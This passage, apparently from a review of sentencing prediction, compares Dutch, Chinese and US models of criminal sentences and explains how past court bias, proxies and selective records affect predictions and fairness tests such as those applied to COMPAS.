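Hartel and colleagues collected 28 such studies from the previous decade, 20 of them American. The studies' R² values ranged from 0.01 to 0.86. The two lowest came from regressions with a single kind of variable, and the three highest came from American studies with 11 to 13 kinds of variable.

Guidelines probably explain part of the high American scores, since they set how much weight judges should give many of the recorded facts. The variables in these studies also include departures from the guidelines, which aren't known until the judge passes sentence, so a regression that uses them describes past sentences well but can't forecast the next one. R² is also normally calculated on the same cases used to fit the regression, so it tends to overstate how well the regression would predict new cases.

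In their own study, Hartel and colleagues wrote a program to extract facts from 25,366 published Dutch judgments and ran the regression on 4,125 prison sentences, which gave an R² of 0.39. They consider this comparable to results from research using fuller court databases. That is fair for the 28 studies as a whole, but three earlier Dutch studies with nine or more kinds of variable reached 0.56 to 0.60. Dutch courts publish only about 5% of their criminal judgments and favour serious cases, so the result may not hold for ordinary cases.

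A language model can try to apply the sentencing guidelines directly instead of learning weights from past sentences. Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tasks over Application Manuals* on 200 US federal cases, using the sentencing manuals from 2021 to 2025. The model had to work out the total offence level, which measures the seriousness of the crime and helps set the recommended range of months. This involves finding the right guideline for each count, applying its adjustments, combining the counts and then making further adjustments. In one case, a defendant faced counts of bank-fraud conspiracy, marijuana conspiracy and aggravated identity theft. The first two combine into a level of 29, but the identity theft has to stay separate and adds a mandatory term.

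GPT-5 found the exact level in at most 15.5% of cases, even when it could search the manual repeatedly. Errors accumulate over long calculations, so a model that gets each step right 91% of the time will get all of 20 independent steps right only about 15% of the time. Exact match counts a one-level error the same as a larger one, so the score doesn't show how many months the errors would add to or take off a sentence. Newer models may do better. Even a perfect calculation wouldn't settle the sentence, because the guidelines are advisory and the judge can choose a sentence outside the range.

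### Models that follow the legal steps

Chinese courts set a sentence in three stages. The judge picks a starting point, raises it to a baseline according to the harm done, and then adjusts it for factors such as surrender or a criminal record. Jin, Zheng and Guo (2025), in *Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability*, built these stages into a formula for intentional injury cases, which they call the saturated mechanistic sentencing model:

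sentence = S[(*a* + *bx*₁ + *cx*₂ + *dx*₃ + *ex*₄) × (1 + *p*₁*z*₁)(1 + *p*₂*z*₂)… × (1 + *q*₁*v*₁ + *q*₂*v*₂ + … + *η*) + *ε*]

- *a* is the starting point, and *x*₁ to *x*₄ are the numbers of victims with slight injuries, minor injuries, serious injuries and fatal injuries. The weights *b* to *e* are the months that each victim adds.
- Each *z* is 1 if a factor that the law applies first is present and 0 if not. Being an accessory is one example. Each *p* is the proportion by which that factor changes the sentence.
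- Each *v* marks another factor, such as surrender or compensation, with its own proportion *q*. The constant *η* covers the average effect of everything else.
- *ε* is noise, the part of the sentence that the model can't explain.
- S keeps the result within the legal limits, which is what "saturated" means here. For a serious injury, anything under 36 months becomes 36 and anything over 120 becomes 120.

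Here is an example with invented weights. The starting point is 60 months, and a second victim with a minor injury adds 6, so the baseline is 66. The defendant was an accessory, which takes off 20% and leaves 52.8. Surrender takes off 20%, compensation takes off 10% and a criminal record adds 10%. The formula sums these three adjustments to −20% before applying them, which gives 42.2 months. If the victim's forgiveness took off another 20%, the result would be 31.7 months, and S would raise it to 36.

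The program learns the weights one case at a time, so they can shift when the guidelines change. For each case, it predicts the sentence, compares it with the actual one and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, carrying over part of the previous adjustment.

A judge could in principle read off how much the model deducts for a surrender, but the weights are harder to interpret than the formula suggests. Jin and colleagues fit the formula by multiplying it out and learning a separate weight for every resulting term, so the weight for two factors together need not equal the product of their separate weights.

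The test used 4,305 judgments, split into minor-injury and serious-injury cases. The accuracy score is 100% minus the average percentage error. The model beat six standard methods, by 3.98% for serious injuries and 1.3% for minor ones. One of the six, a decision-tree method called LightGBM, scored 86.4% for serious injuries and 76.2% for minor ones, so the new model scored roughly 90% and 77%, or somewhat higher.

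These scores are less impressive than they seem, because the statutory limits alone prevent very large errors and the six methods used for comparison don't include a trivial rule such as always predicting the median sentence. If every serious case ended with a term between 36 and 48 months, always predicting 42 months would score at least 83%.

The inputs are a bigger problem for forecasting. Jin and colleagues took 82 features from finished judgments, including the court's reasoning and the articles of law it cited. One feature, "self-defence", records whether the court accepted that the defendant acted in self-defence, which a lawyer can only guess before the ruling.

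Jin and colleagues also estimated that a predictor that knew the true weights could score at most 95.13% on serious injuries and 83.61% on minor ones. They calculated these ceilings from the noise, which is the gap between the formula and the actual sentences. Its standard deviation is 9.2 months for serious cases and 3.4 for minor ones. The ceiling is higher for serious cases, even though they are harder to predict in months, because dividing by their longer sentences makes the errors look smaller and the legal minimum hides some of them.

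The ceilings apply only to this formula with these features. A model with more information could beat them, because some of the noise may come from facts that the 82 features leave out. The calculation also divides the error by the actual sentence, which it treats as fixed and known. Since percentage error favours low predictions, a model that lowered its predictions might beat the ceiling without any more information about the cases.

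The follow-up by Dai and colleagues used far more data, 87,588 judgments on minor injuries and 9,228 on serious ones, all from 2019 to 2024. They kept the legal formula but replaced the constant *η* with the output of a small neural network, which can vary from case to case. Their accuracy scores in the table include the allowance for discretion.

| Model | Minor injury | Serious injury |
|---|---|---|
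| Legal formula alone | 80.7% | 90.6% |
| Neural network alone | 85.7% | 94.4% |
| Both combined | 86.7% | 95.3% |

Both combined scores are above Jin and colleagues' ceilings, but the allowance gives many wrong predictions a perfect score, so this isn't a breakthrough. A neural network scores only about one point lower without the legal steps, so the best reason to include them is that people can check them.

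Some of these scores may also be too high. Dai and colleagues ran each model that starts from random weights ten times and kept the best run. Their inputs include "probation", and if that means the court suspended the sentence, the model received part of the decision it was supposed to predict.

### Classifiers and language models on Chinese judgments

Most other work predicts the term from a written description of the facts. Chen, Li and colleagues built their system, MSR², on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. It lists the factors that affect the sentence and searches statutes, legal books, earlier judgments and 200 local sentencing guidelines when it needs a rule. It then gives a term in months, which the researchers convert to one of ten ranges. They trained the model with a reward for the right range and a smaller reward for factors that another language model judged to be supported by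 the case facts.

They trained it on cases from CAIL2018, the large Chinese benchmark, and tested it on other cases from that benchmark and on 1,698 cases from a second collection, CJO22. The table shows how often each method chose the correct range of sentence lengths.

| Method | CAIL2018 | CJO22 |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts with a simple classifier | 42.1% | 33.2% |
| BERT, trained on labelled cases | 42.3% | 33.6% |
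| Qwen3-8B, prompted for an answer | 11.4% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, prompted for an answer | 38.1% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on the cases | 41.8% | 37.6% |
| MSR² | 46.2% | 44.3% |

On CAIL2018, MSR² is only four points ahead of counting words, and its lead on macro F1 is just 0.29 to 0.27. MSR² holds up much better on the second collection, where the simple classifiers drop by about nine points. This suggests that the simple classifiers rely on wording specific to the cases they trained on.

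Searching the local guidelines and other sources, as well as statutes, seems to improve accuracy. At one checkpoint in training, MSR² got 38.4% of sentence lengths right on CJO22, while a version that could search only statutes got 34.2%. Among models that were only prompted, larger ones were far more accurate, so the strongest models of 2026, which weren't in this test, could well do better.

Even the 46% score comes from easier cases, because Chen, Li and colleagues followed earlier work in removing death sentences, life sentences, cases without a prison term, and cases with several charges or several applicable articles of law.

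Accuracy also depends on the test cases. BERT predicted 19% of prison terms correctly on the evenly sampled CAIL2018 cases that Yang and colleagues used to test LegalEvolver, compared with 42% in the MSR² test. TopJudge, an older neural model, got 20% in their test and 36% in the MSR² test. The two teams may also have grouped the terms differently. LegalEvolver's 22% therefore doesn't show that it is worse than MSR². On a second collection, in which each case has several defendants, LegalEvolver got 26% right.

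In *LegalGraphRAG* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model given the correct legal documents for each case predicted sentences with a mean absolute error of 24.3 months. The error rose to 31.7 months when the researchers mixed in six plausible but irrelevant documents. Real searches return irrelevant documents too, so the higher figure may be closer to what a user would get.

General language models without legal fine-tuning produced the worst result. In *LLMs on Trial* (2025), Hu, Xue and colleagues gave 16 of them the facts of Chinese criminal cases and asked for a sentence, mainly to test whether irrelevant details changed the answer. The models' sentences differed from the actual ones by about 65 months on average, and the average percentage error was 219%.

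Because a prediction that is too short can't be more than 100% off, the average error of 219% means that some predicted sentences must have been much too long. Hu and colleagues take it to mean that the models are generally several times harsher than the courts, but a few very long predictions could raise the average that much. For example, four perfect predictions and one of 72 months for a 6-month sentence would have an average error of 220%.

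It is tempting to line these figures up and conclude that retrieval cuts the error from 65 months to 24, or that a legal formula cuts it to almost nothing. The studies differ in too many ways for that:

- **The cases.** For minor injuries, the sentences that Jin and colleagues predict lie between 6 and 36 months, so no error can exceed 30. Hu and colleagues' cases cover many crimes, and a single murder case can add more than ten years of error.
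- **The inputs.** Jin and colleagues use the court's own findings, and the 24.3 months assumes that someone has already found the right documents.
- **The models.** Hu and colleagues average over 16 mostly small or mid-sized models, which hides how well the best one did.
- **The score.** An error in months can't be converted to a share of correct ranges without the individual predictions.

A fair comparison would test all the systems on the same recent cases, give them only the facts known before sentencing, and report their errors in months and as percentages, alongside the errors of a trivial rule.

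### How much judges differ

Suppose two judges at the same court split similar cases evenly, and one gives 30 months where the other gives 36. A model whose inputs don't identify the judge will have an average error of at least three months, however detailed its data about the case.

As with asylum decisions, a gap between judges is weak evidence that the judges themselves differ unless the court assigns cases at random. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reuses data from a 2010 study by Green and Winik of 1,003 people arrested on drug charges in Washington, D.C., in 2002 and 2003. The court assigned the judges at random, so each judge's defendants should be alike on average, and a large gap in average sentences would come from the judges. Green and Winik used these gaps to study whether prison affects later arrests.

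Comparing judges' average sentences understates how much they disagree. If one judge is harsh on theft and lenient on drugs, and another is the opposite, their averages can match even though they would sentence almost every defendant differently.

If Jin and colleagues' formula is right, the noise in their model means that about 95% of sentences for minor injuries should fall within 6.7 months of the prediction, and about 95% of those for serious injuries within 18 months, before the legal limits apply. For a minor injury, that 13.4-month range covers almost half of what the law allows.

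That noise is an imperfect measure of how much judges differ. It includes the effects of facts that the judgments don't mention, which would make judges look more inconsistent than they are. But it leaves out disagreements earlier in the decision, such as whether to accept a claim of self-defence, because those change the model's inputs.

Such disagreements are probably common, since many of the factors require judgment. A theft counts as pickpocketing in China only if it happened in a public place and the victim was carrying the property, and both can be arguable. When Chen, Li and colleagues asked three legal experts to rate MSR²'s lists of sentencing factors in 200 cases, the experts' scores correlated at only 0.64.

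A range with a probability attached, such as "an 80% chance of between 8 and 15 months", would be more useful than a single number to a defendant deciding whether to plead guilty. It would show how uncertain the prediction is, and researchers could check whether about 80% of such ranges contain the actual sentence.

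## How past bias enters the data and the predictions

If courts have given one group longer sentences for the same conduct, a model that closely copies those courts will also predict longer sentences for that group, and doing so will raise its test score.

### What the sentencing records show

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Demographic Differences in Federal Sentencing* (2023) covers 309,411 people whom federal courts sentenced in fiscal years 2017 to 2021. It uses regression to estimate how much sentences differed between groups when the other recorded facts were the same. By this estimate, Black men's sentences were 13.4% longer than white men's, and Hispanic men's were 11.2% longer. Women's sentences were 29.2% shorter than men's.

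Most of the racial and ethnic gap in men's sentences comes from the decision whether to send someone to prison. Where the law allowed probation, Black men were 23.4% less likely than white men to get it, and Hispanic men 26.6% less likely. Among men who went to prison, Black men's terms were only 4.7% longer than white men's, and Hispanic men's 1.9% longer. This smaller gap comes mainly from short terms. Black men's terms were 6.8% longer than white men's among terms of up to 18 months, but about 1% shorter among terms over five years.

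The Commission controlled for the recommended sentence, the type of offence, criminal history, weapons, mandatory minimums, guilty pleas, age, education and citizenship, among other things. It had no data on the choices police and prosecutors made before the case reached the judge, and little on the defendant's background. It did not say what caused the gaps. The gap between Black and white men fell from 19.1% in its previous report, which covered 2012 to 2016, to 13.4%, but the fall is hard to interpret because the Commission changed four of its controls and added six.

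Much of the debate about ethnic disparities in sentencing in England and Wales relied on an incorrect figure. The Lammy Review, a 2017 official inquiry, reported that the odds of prison for drug offenders were 240% higher for ethnic minorities than for white offenders. *Ethnic Disparities in Sentencing in England and Wales* (Pina-Sánchez and Guilfoyle, 2025) traced this figure to an odds ratio of 2.37, which means the odds were about 140% higher. The study that produced this ratio also found no significant gap for sexual or violent offences.

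A later study by the Sentencing Council, which writes the English sentencing guidelines, controlled for more than 30 legal factors, including the quantity of drugs and the offender's role. Black drug offenders still had 40% higher odds of custody than white ones. If half of white offenders in comparable cases went to prison, about 58% of Black offenders would. As in the United States, the length of the prison term differed much less. These results come from the Crown Court, which hears the more serious cases. Magistrates' courts impose over 90% of sentences, and Pina-Sánchez and Guilfoyle knew of no study of ethnic gaps in those courts with comparable controls.

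### Why a remaining gap is evidence but not proof

A sentencing gap between groups that remains after controls could come from unequal treatment or from a legitimate difference that nobody recorded. The Sentencing Council's data, for example, leave out whether the offender helped prosecutors with other cases and much of what probation officers write in their reports to the judge. A missing fact can explain the gap only if it affects the sentence, is more common in one group, and is not already captured by the recorded facts.

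Pina-Sánchez and other researchers used simulated data to work out how strong a single missing fact would have to be to explain the gap. In one of their scenarios, the fact raises the chance of custody by at least 10% and applies to 70% of white offenders and 84% of Black offenders. Pina-Sánchez and Guilfoyle think such a fact is highly improbable and conclude that the gap for drug offences is unwarranted. A single fact would probably have to be even stronger or more unevenly distributed than that, because one that adds ten percentage points to the chance of custody and is 14 points more common in one group creates a gap of only 1.4 points, well short of the 8.3 in the example above. But several weaker facts could together explain the gap, so the case for unequal treatment is strong but not conclusive.

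Unequal treatment can exist even when a regression shows no gap in sentences. Suppose two men commit the same burglary, and police find a gun in each man's car. A federal prosecutor can leave out the gun or charge it as well, which may add a mandatory five years to the burglary sentence. If the burglary alone carries 24 months and the prosecutor charges the gun in only one case, one man gets 24 months and the other 84. A regression that controls for the charge attributes the 60-month difference to the charges, so it shows no unequal treatment.

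Rehavi and Starr (2014), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, avoided this problem by starting from the arrest. They linked the records of 36,659 male US citizens arrested in the fiscal years 2006 to 2008 and compared Black and white men with the same arrest offence and similar criminal histories. Differences in these factors explained most of the raw gap in sentences, but a gap of about 9% remained, or nearly 13% in a broader sample that included drug cases. Black men had 1.75 times the odds of facing a charge with a mandatory minimum, and the decision to bring such a charge could alone account for more than half of the remaining gap. Arrest isn't a neutral starting point either, since it depends on whom the police stop and search.

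The Commission controls for factors determined much later in the process, including the mandatory minimum and the judge's own decision whether to sentence below the recommended range. If judges go below the range more readily for white men, controlling for that decision removes part of the unequal treatment from the estimate.

Remorse is an even harder case, and *Estimating Discrimination in Sentencing* (Pina-Sánchez, Hamilton and Tennant, 2025) uses it to explain the dilemma. Genuine remorse is a lawful reason for a shorter sentence, so leaving it out of an analysis can make a justified difference look like bias. But the judge decides whether the remorse is genuine, and a prejudiced judge may believe it less often from some defendants, so including it can hide bias. *Racially Determined Case Characteristics* (Guilfoyle and Pina-Sánchez, 2024) found that, among drug offenders, judges were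 47% more likely to find remorse in white offenders than in Black ones, and 45% more likely to find good character.

No choice of controls solves this, so Pina-Sánchez, Hamilton and Tennant treat the choice as a source of uncertainty that researchers should report. In their analysis of American drug-trafficking cases, the gap between Black and white offenders was fairly consistent, but the results for Hispanic offenders were inconclusive.

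Past bias can enter a prediction model through the inputs its developers choose. For instance, the Chinese sentencing formula of Jin and colleagues uses the court's own finding on self-defence. If judges are less likely to believe self-defence claims from one group, the formula treats the biased findings as facts and calculates longer sentences from them.

### Biased labels and proxies

Suppose groups A and B are equal in size and conduct, but courts gave every member of A 20 months and every member of B 24. The four extra months are label bias, which is unfairness in the recorded decisions that a model learns as if it were correct. A model that is given each defendant's group will predict 20 months for A and 24 for B.

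Most developers would leave the group out of the model's inputs. But suppose the inputs include each defendant's neighbourhood, and 80% of A live in the north of the city while 80% of B live in the south. Neighbourhood is then a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected trait. Four in five northern defendants got 20 months and the rest got 24, so the model predicts the northern average of 20.8 months for defendants there. In the south it predicts 23.2 months.

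Group A's average prediction is therefore 0.8 × 20.8 + 0.2 × 23.2, or about 21.3 months, and B's is about 22.7. The gap has shrunk from 4 months to 1.44, so about a third of it remains even though the model never had the group as an input. For members of A who live in the south, the model predicts 23.2 months, which is longer than the 20 months the courts gave them.

| Model | Average for A | Average for B | Gap | Mean absolute error against the record |
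|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the group | 20 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| Knows only the neighbourhood | 21.3 | 22.7 | 1.4 | 1.28 |
| Gives everyone 20 months | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2 |

A model scores better on accuracy when it copies more of the disparity. The model that copies all of it has a perfect score, and the only one that treats the groups equally comes last. Predicting a different sentence for everyone wouldn't improve that model's score, because any single sentence from 20 to 24 months gives the same average error of 2 months. If 20 months was the right sentence for everyone, and researchers could score the models against it, the model that treats the groups equally would have no error and the other two would each be off by 2 months on average. But the record doesn't contain the right sentence, and 22 or 24 months might be just as defensible as 20.

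The share of the gap that remains is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is how often neighbourhood matches group. At 50%, neighbourhood gives no information about group and the gap disappears, while at 90% nearly two-thirds of it remains. Several weak proxies together can predict group as well as a strong one. If three independent inputs each match the group 80% of the time, the majority of them matches it about 90% of the time.

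The size of the surviving gap also depends on how the model is trained. The predictions of 20.8 and 23.2 months are averages, which a model learns when it is trained to minimise squared error. If it is trained to minimise mean absolute error instead, it learns the median, which is 20 months in the north and 24 in the south. Its error then falls to 0.8 months, but the surviving gap rises to 2.4 months, or 60% of the original gap.

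If judges then followed the neighbourhood model, everyone in the north would get 20.8 months and everyone in the south 23.2. The next model, trained on those sentences, would predict them perfectly from the neighbourhood. A court that checked only accuracy would see an improvement, but the gap of 1.44 months would remain permanently.

Real proxies for a protected trait such as race are harder to remove than the neighbourhood in an invented example. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi name ZIP code and age, which can be a proxy because Black defendants in American criminal data tend to be younger than white ones. Deleting age would discard information that courts may properly consider. COMPAS did not use race as an input, yet its scores correlated with race. Leaving out a protected trait can also cause errors. For example, a reoffending score that ignores sex may overestimate women's risk.

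Some of the strongest proxies are ordinary legal facts. ADR UK's *Ethnicity, gender, remand, plea and sentencing* (2025) reports that, in linked court records from England and Wales, Black men had 77% higher odds of pleading not guilty than White British men, and Asian men 67% higher, after controls. Men who pleaded not guilty were nearly three times as likely to go to prison as those who pleaded guilty, and men held in custody before trial were nine times as likely as those who weren't. Both facts would therefore help a model predict prison sentences. But ADR UK suggests that distrust of the justice system may explain some of the not-guilty pleas. If so, a model that uses plea would predict a higher risk of prison for defendants whose pleas reflect that distrust.

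### Missing and misrecorded facts

The race recorded in the data is often an official's guess. In the English data on remorse and good character, Guilfoyle and Pina-Sánchez had only the police officer's perception of the offender's ethnicity. Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, make a similar point about the best-known test of COMPAS for racial bias, in which journalists took each defendant's race from the Broward County Sheriff's Office in Florida. Critics argued at length over the algorithm but largely ignored how the sheriff's office had assigned the categories.

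Such mistakes usually make a gap look smaller. If officials put one person in ten in the wrong group, each recorded group includes some people from the other. The averages in the example become 20.4 and 23.6, and the true gap of 4 months appears as 3.2. The gap can instead look larger if officials are more likely to record someone as Black when the offence is serious, because the label then partly reflects how serious the offence is.

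Missing facts do more harm when they are missing more often for one group. In 2021, inspectors of the English probation service examined 51 reports written for judges about ethnic minority offenders and judged 21 insufficient. If a report leaves out a steady job or a sick parent, the judge may pass a longer sentence than the full facts would justify. In the training data, an omitted job looks the same as no job, so a model cannot detect that the sentence was based on an incomplete report. It may also predict a longer sentence for the next defendant with a poor report, even if the judge is fair.

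### Cases that never reach the record

Police don't arrest everyone who breaks the law, and prosecutors drop or divert some of the cases they receive. A sentencing dataset contains only the cases that remain. Similarly, civil datasets lack most settled and unpublished cases.

Uneven policing can hide bias as well as create it. Suppose 100 people in each group commit a serious offence that carries a 24-month sentence, and another 100 commit a minor one that carries 6 months. Police arrest all the serious offenders, but only 20 of the minor offenders in group A and 80 in group B. If judges treat everyone alike, the average sentence is 21 months for A and 16 for B, so the group that police target more heavily appears to be treated more leniently. Even if judges added 20% to every sentence in group B, its average would still be lower.

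Controlling for the offence fixes this if the record separates serious cases from minor ones. Often it does so only roughly, because two cases with the same charge can differ a great deal. The problem returns at the next sentencing through criminal history, because the 80 minor offenders from group B now have convictions and 80 equally guilty people from group A don't. A model that adds months for a previous conviction will then predict longer sentences for the group B offenders, even if the later court is unbiased.

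### Outcomes seen only for some defendants

A model that predicts the length of prison terms can train only on people who were sent to prison. Researchers working on Chinese judgments routinely drop cases without a prison term. A developer who did the same with American federal cases would leave out the choice between prison and probation, where the U.S. Sentencing Commission found the largest racial gaps. The model could reproduce prison terms with a gap of under 5% between Black and white men and look nearly fair, but anyone using it would be assuming that the defendant goes to prison.

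Dropping probation cases can also distort the comparison of prison terms. If judges give probation to white defendants for minor offences and short prison terms to others for the same offences, the short terms lower the other group's average. This may partly explain why, in the Commission's figures, Hispanic women's sentences were 27.8% longer than white women's when probation counted as zero months, but 5.9% shorter among women who went to prison. The controls should remove some of this effect, but only where they capture how minor the offence was.

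Bail data have the opposite problem, because researchers can observe missed court dates and new arrests only for people whom a judge released. Judges also react to things that datasets leave out, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, so the people they release differ from the people they detain even when their records match. If judges want more reassurance before releasing a Black defendant than a white one, the Black defendants they release will be safer than the released white defendants with the same record. A risk score trained on the released defendants will then underestimate the risk of the Black defendants whom judges detained.

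*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) develops quasi-experimental methods for this setting, which use chance features of a system, such as random assignment of judges, in place of an experiment. If one judge releases nearly everyone and another is strict, and both receive similar defendants, the lenient judge's cases show roughly how the people detained by the strict judge would have behaved if released. For sentence length, random assignment can show only that judges differ, not which of them is fair.

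### Using a model to find disparity

A model that accurately reproduces past sentencing can also help to reveal bias in it. In the example, the model given the group as an input predicts four more months for a member of B than for a member of A with the same conduct, which is the disparity a researcher would want to find. For this use, the protected trait has to be among the inputs, contrary to the usual advice. The Commission's regression already works this way. A more flexible model could estimate, for each Black defendant, the sentence that courts have given white defendants with the same file, but a missing fact or a biased control would distort its estimates just as much.

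The reply is good as long as nobody uses the same predictions to recommend sentences and court records are open. France, for example, bans analysing judges by name, which makes it a crime to check whether a particular judge treats groups differently.

In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court required defendants to show intentional bias in their own case, so a statistical pattern of racial disparity wasn't enough. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants use statistics to show that prosecutors or courts in their county treated similar defendants of another race less severely. Few defence lawyers can afford a statistician, so Komarla built Redo.io, a free platform based on 95,000 state prison records. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes the platform.

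The platform counts past outcomes and doesn't predict new ones. A lawyer first defines a set of similar cases, such as robberies in Contra Costa County, and an outcome, such as extra time for using a gun. Suppose 40 of 100 Black defendants and 20 of 100 white defendants got the extra time. Ordinary code then calculates three statistics:

- The relative risk is 40% ÷ 20%, or 2.
- The odds ratio is (40 × 80) ÷ (60 × 20), or about 2.7.
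- The chi-square statistic is about 9.5, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level.

A language model, GPT-5-mini, uses these results to write a report for the court. Komarla did not use it for the arithmetic because language models had often got such calculations wrong in earlier tests.

Evaluators with training in statistics gave 30 of these reports an average score of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5-mini, which wrote the reports, gave them 0.71. The reports scored lowest on sample size, with about 0.6 from the evaluators and about 0.5 from the model. They usually stated how many people were in each group but didn't explain what a small or lopsided sample means for the result. This is a serious fault, because a small sample can leave the result very uncertain. One comparison of drug crimes had an odds ratio of 0.48 with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 2.38,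 so the data were consistent with a large gap in either direction or no gap.

GPT-5-mini was also unreliable at reconciling the three statistics. A lawyer who reads that the odds are 2.7 times as high may tell the judge that Black defendants were 2.7 times as likely to get extra time, when they were twice as likely. People misinterpret odds ratios too, as the Lammy Review did with its 240% figure. GPT-5-mini is a small model, and stronger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

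Its one perfect score was for attributing gaps to systemic causes rather than to a group's criminality. The prompt had told it to do that, so the score mainly shows that it followed instructions. The instruction helps keep a language model from repeating old prejudices, but it also requires a conclusion about causes that the statistics alone can't support. A careful analyst would say that the gap is consistent with unequal treatment and list the facts that might explain it.

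The platform has two further weaknesses. Its records cover only cases that ended in prison, so they can't be used to study who got probation. Lawyers can also redefine "similar cases" as often as they like. Even if there were no real disparity, a lawyer who tried 20 independent definitions would have a 64% chance of finding at least one result significant at the 5% level. Komarla presents the ability to rerun an analysis quickly as an advantage, and it does help when a judge asks for another control, but the other side should be able to see every version the lawyer ran.

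A California committee that reviews the penal code found only three cases in which a trial court had decided a statistical claim on its merits after a hearing. The defendant lost in two of them, where the courts rejected the expert's method and faulted the defence for not giving examples of people whom prosecutors had charged differently for similar conduct. Redo.io can also search for individual cases that resemble the defendant's, which may help lawyers find such examples.

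## Comparing error rates between groups

Researchers often check a model for bias by splitting its test cases into groups, such as men and women, and comparing its error rates for each. There are several such rates, and a model can have similar results for two groups on one but very different results on another.

### The main tests

Suppose a model predicts whether defendants will go to prison, and researchers test it on 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B. The court sent 500 people in A and 300 in B to prison, so the base rates (how common the outcome is in each group) are 50% and 30%. The model predicts prison for 500 people in A, 350 of them correctly, and for 300 people in B, 210 of them correctly.

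| Test | What has to be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | Share of all predictions that are correct | 70% | 82% |
| Equal false positive rates | Among people who avoided prison, the share with a prediction of prison | 30% | 13% |
| Equal false negative rates | Among people who went to prison, the share with a prediction of no prison | 30% | 30% |
| Equal precision | Among predictions of prison, the share that came true | 70% | 70% |
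| Equal rates of adverse predictions | Share of the whole group with a prediction of prison | 50% | 30% |

The model passes two of these tests and fails three. Researchers also call equal precision "predictive parity" and equal rates of adverse predictions "demographic parity". A model with equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates satisfies "equalised odds".

A model is calibrated within groups if its probabilities match actual frequencies in A and in B separately. Its precision can still differ between the groups. Suppose such a model predicts prison whenever the probability is above 50%. If half of its prison predictions for A have a probability of 90% and half have 60%, then 75% of them will come true. If all of its prison predictions for B have a probability of 60%, only 60% will come true.

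Which test matters depends on who is asking. A defendant who is predicted to go to prison wants to know how often such predictions come true, which is precision. A defendant who took a bad plea deal because a model wrongly predicted prison was harmed by a false positive.

### Why a model can't pass them all

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that four of these quantities are tied together by one equation:

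FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the group's base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is precision, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The false positive rate equals the odds of prison in the group, times the number of wrong prison predictions per correct one, times the share of actual prison sentences that the model correctly predicts.

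In the example, precision is 0.7 and the false negative rate is 0.3 in both groups, so the base rates settle the rest:

- Group A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 0.30
- Group B: 0.3/0.7 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.13

Counting people gives the same answer. In A, the model correctly predicts prison for 350 people and wrongly predicts it for 150 of the 500 who avoided it, a false positive rate of 30%. In B, it correctly predicts prison for 210 people and wrongly predicts it for 90 of the 700 who avoided it, a rate of about 13%. Retraining can't solve this problem, because when base rates differ, a model with equal precision in both groups can't also have equal false positive and false negative rates, unless it never wrongly predicts prison for anyone.

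A developer can choose which test to fail, but one group's error rate may then rise sharply. Lowering A's false positive rate to 13% while keeping its precision at 0.7 would raise its false negative rate from 30% to 70%. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be better to let precision differ between groups, for example by using a separate cut-off for each.

This result came out of a dispute about COMPAS, which predicts reoffending. For *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. COMPAS was wrong about Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, COMPAS's maker, replied that its high-risk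 labels were about equally precise for both groups.

The first version of Chouldechova's paper, Chouldechova (2016), gives the error rates. The precision figures in the last row follow from the equation.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, according to the data | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | about 62% | about 59% |

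Both sides' figures were correct, but with reoffending rates of 51% and 39%, no imperfect score could have met both sides' fairness criteria. The choice of criterion still matters to defendants. If a high-risk label added 12 months to a sentence, Black defendants who didn't reoffend would get 12 × (0.45 − 0.23), or about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who didn't reoffend.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2021 review that found pretrial risk tools about equally valid across racial and ethnic groups, although three studies found them less valid for defendants of colour. The review relied on precision, and they note that comparing error rates might have led to a different conclusion.

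### When the target is a judge's decision

The base rate in the COMPAS data is meant to measure how many defendants reoffended, but it misses many of them because American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. For a model that predicts court decisions, the base rate is calculated from the court's own decisions, so any bias in those decisions becomes part of the standard used to test the model.

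When court decisions are biased, comparing only the error rates measured against them can make an unbiased model look biased. Suppose two groups of 1,000 defendants, A and B, behaved identically and 30% of each should have gone to prison, but the court imprisoned 50% of A and 30% of B. A model that copies the court perfectly makes no errors, so it is calibrated and its accuracy, precision and error rates are equal across the groups. Only its rate of prison predictions differs, at 50% for A and 30% for B. A model that instead predicts prison for exactly the 30% in each group who should have gone misses 200 of the 500 prison sentences in A and none in B, so its false negative rates are 40% and 0%.

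Equal rates of adverse predictions would be a poor replacement, because if group A's offences really were more serious, the court would be right to imprison a larger share of its members. An auditor needs outside evidence on whether the base rates are justified, such as regressions on sentencing records.

Copying a court's bias isn't always a fault in a model either. A lawyer for someone in group A needs to know that the court will probably send the client to prison, and a forecast adjusted down to 30% would be falsely reassuring. If a judge used the forecast as a guide to the right sentence, the adjusted version would be much safer.

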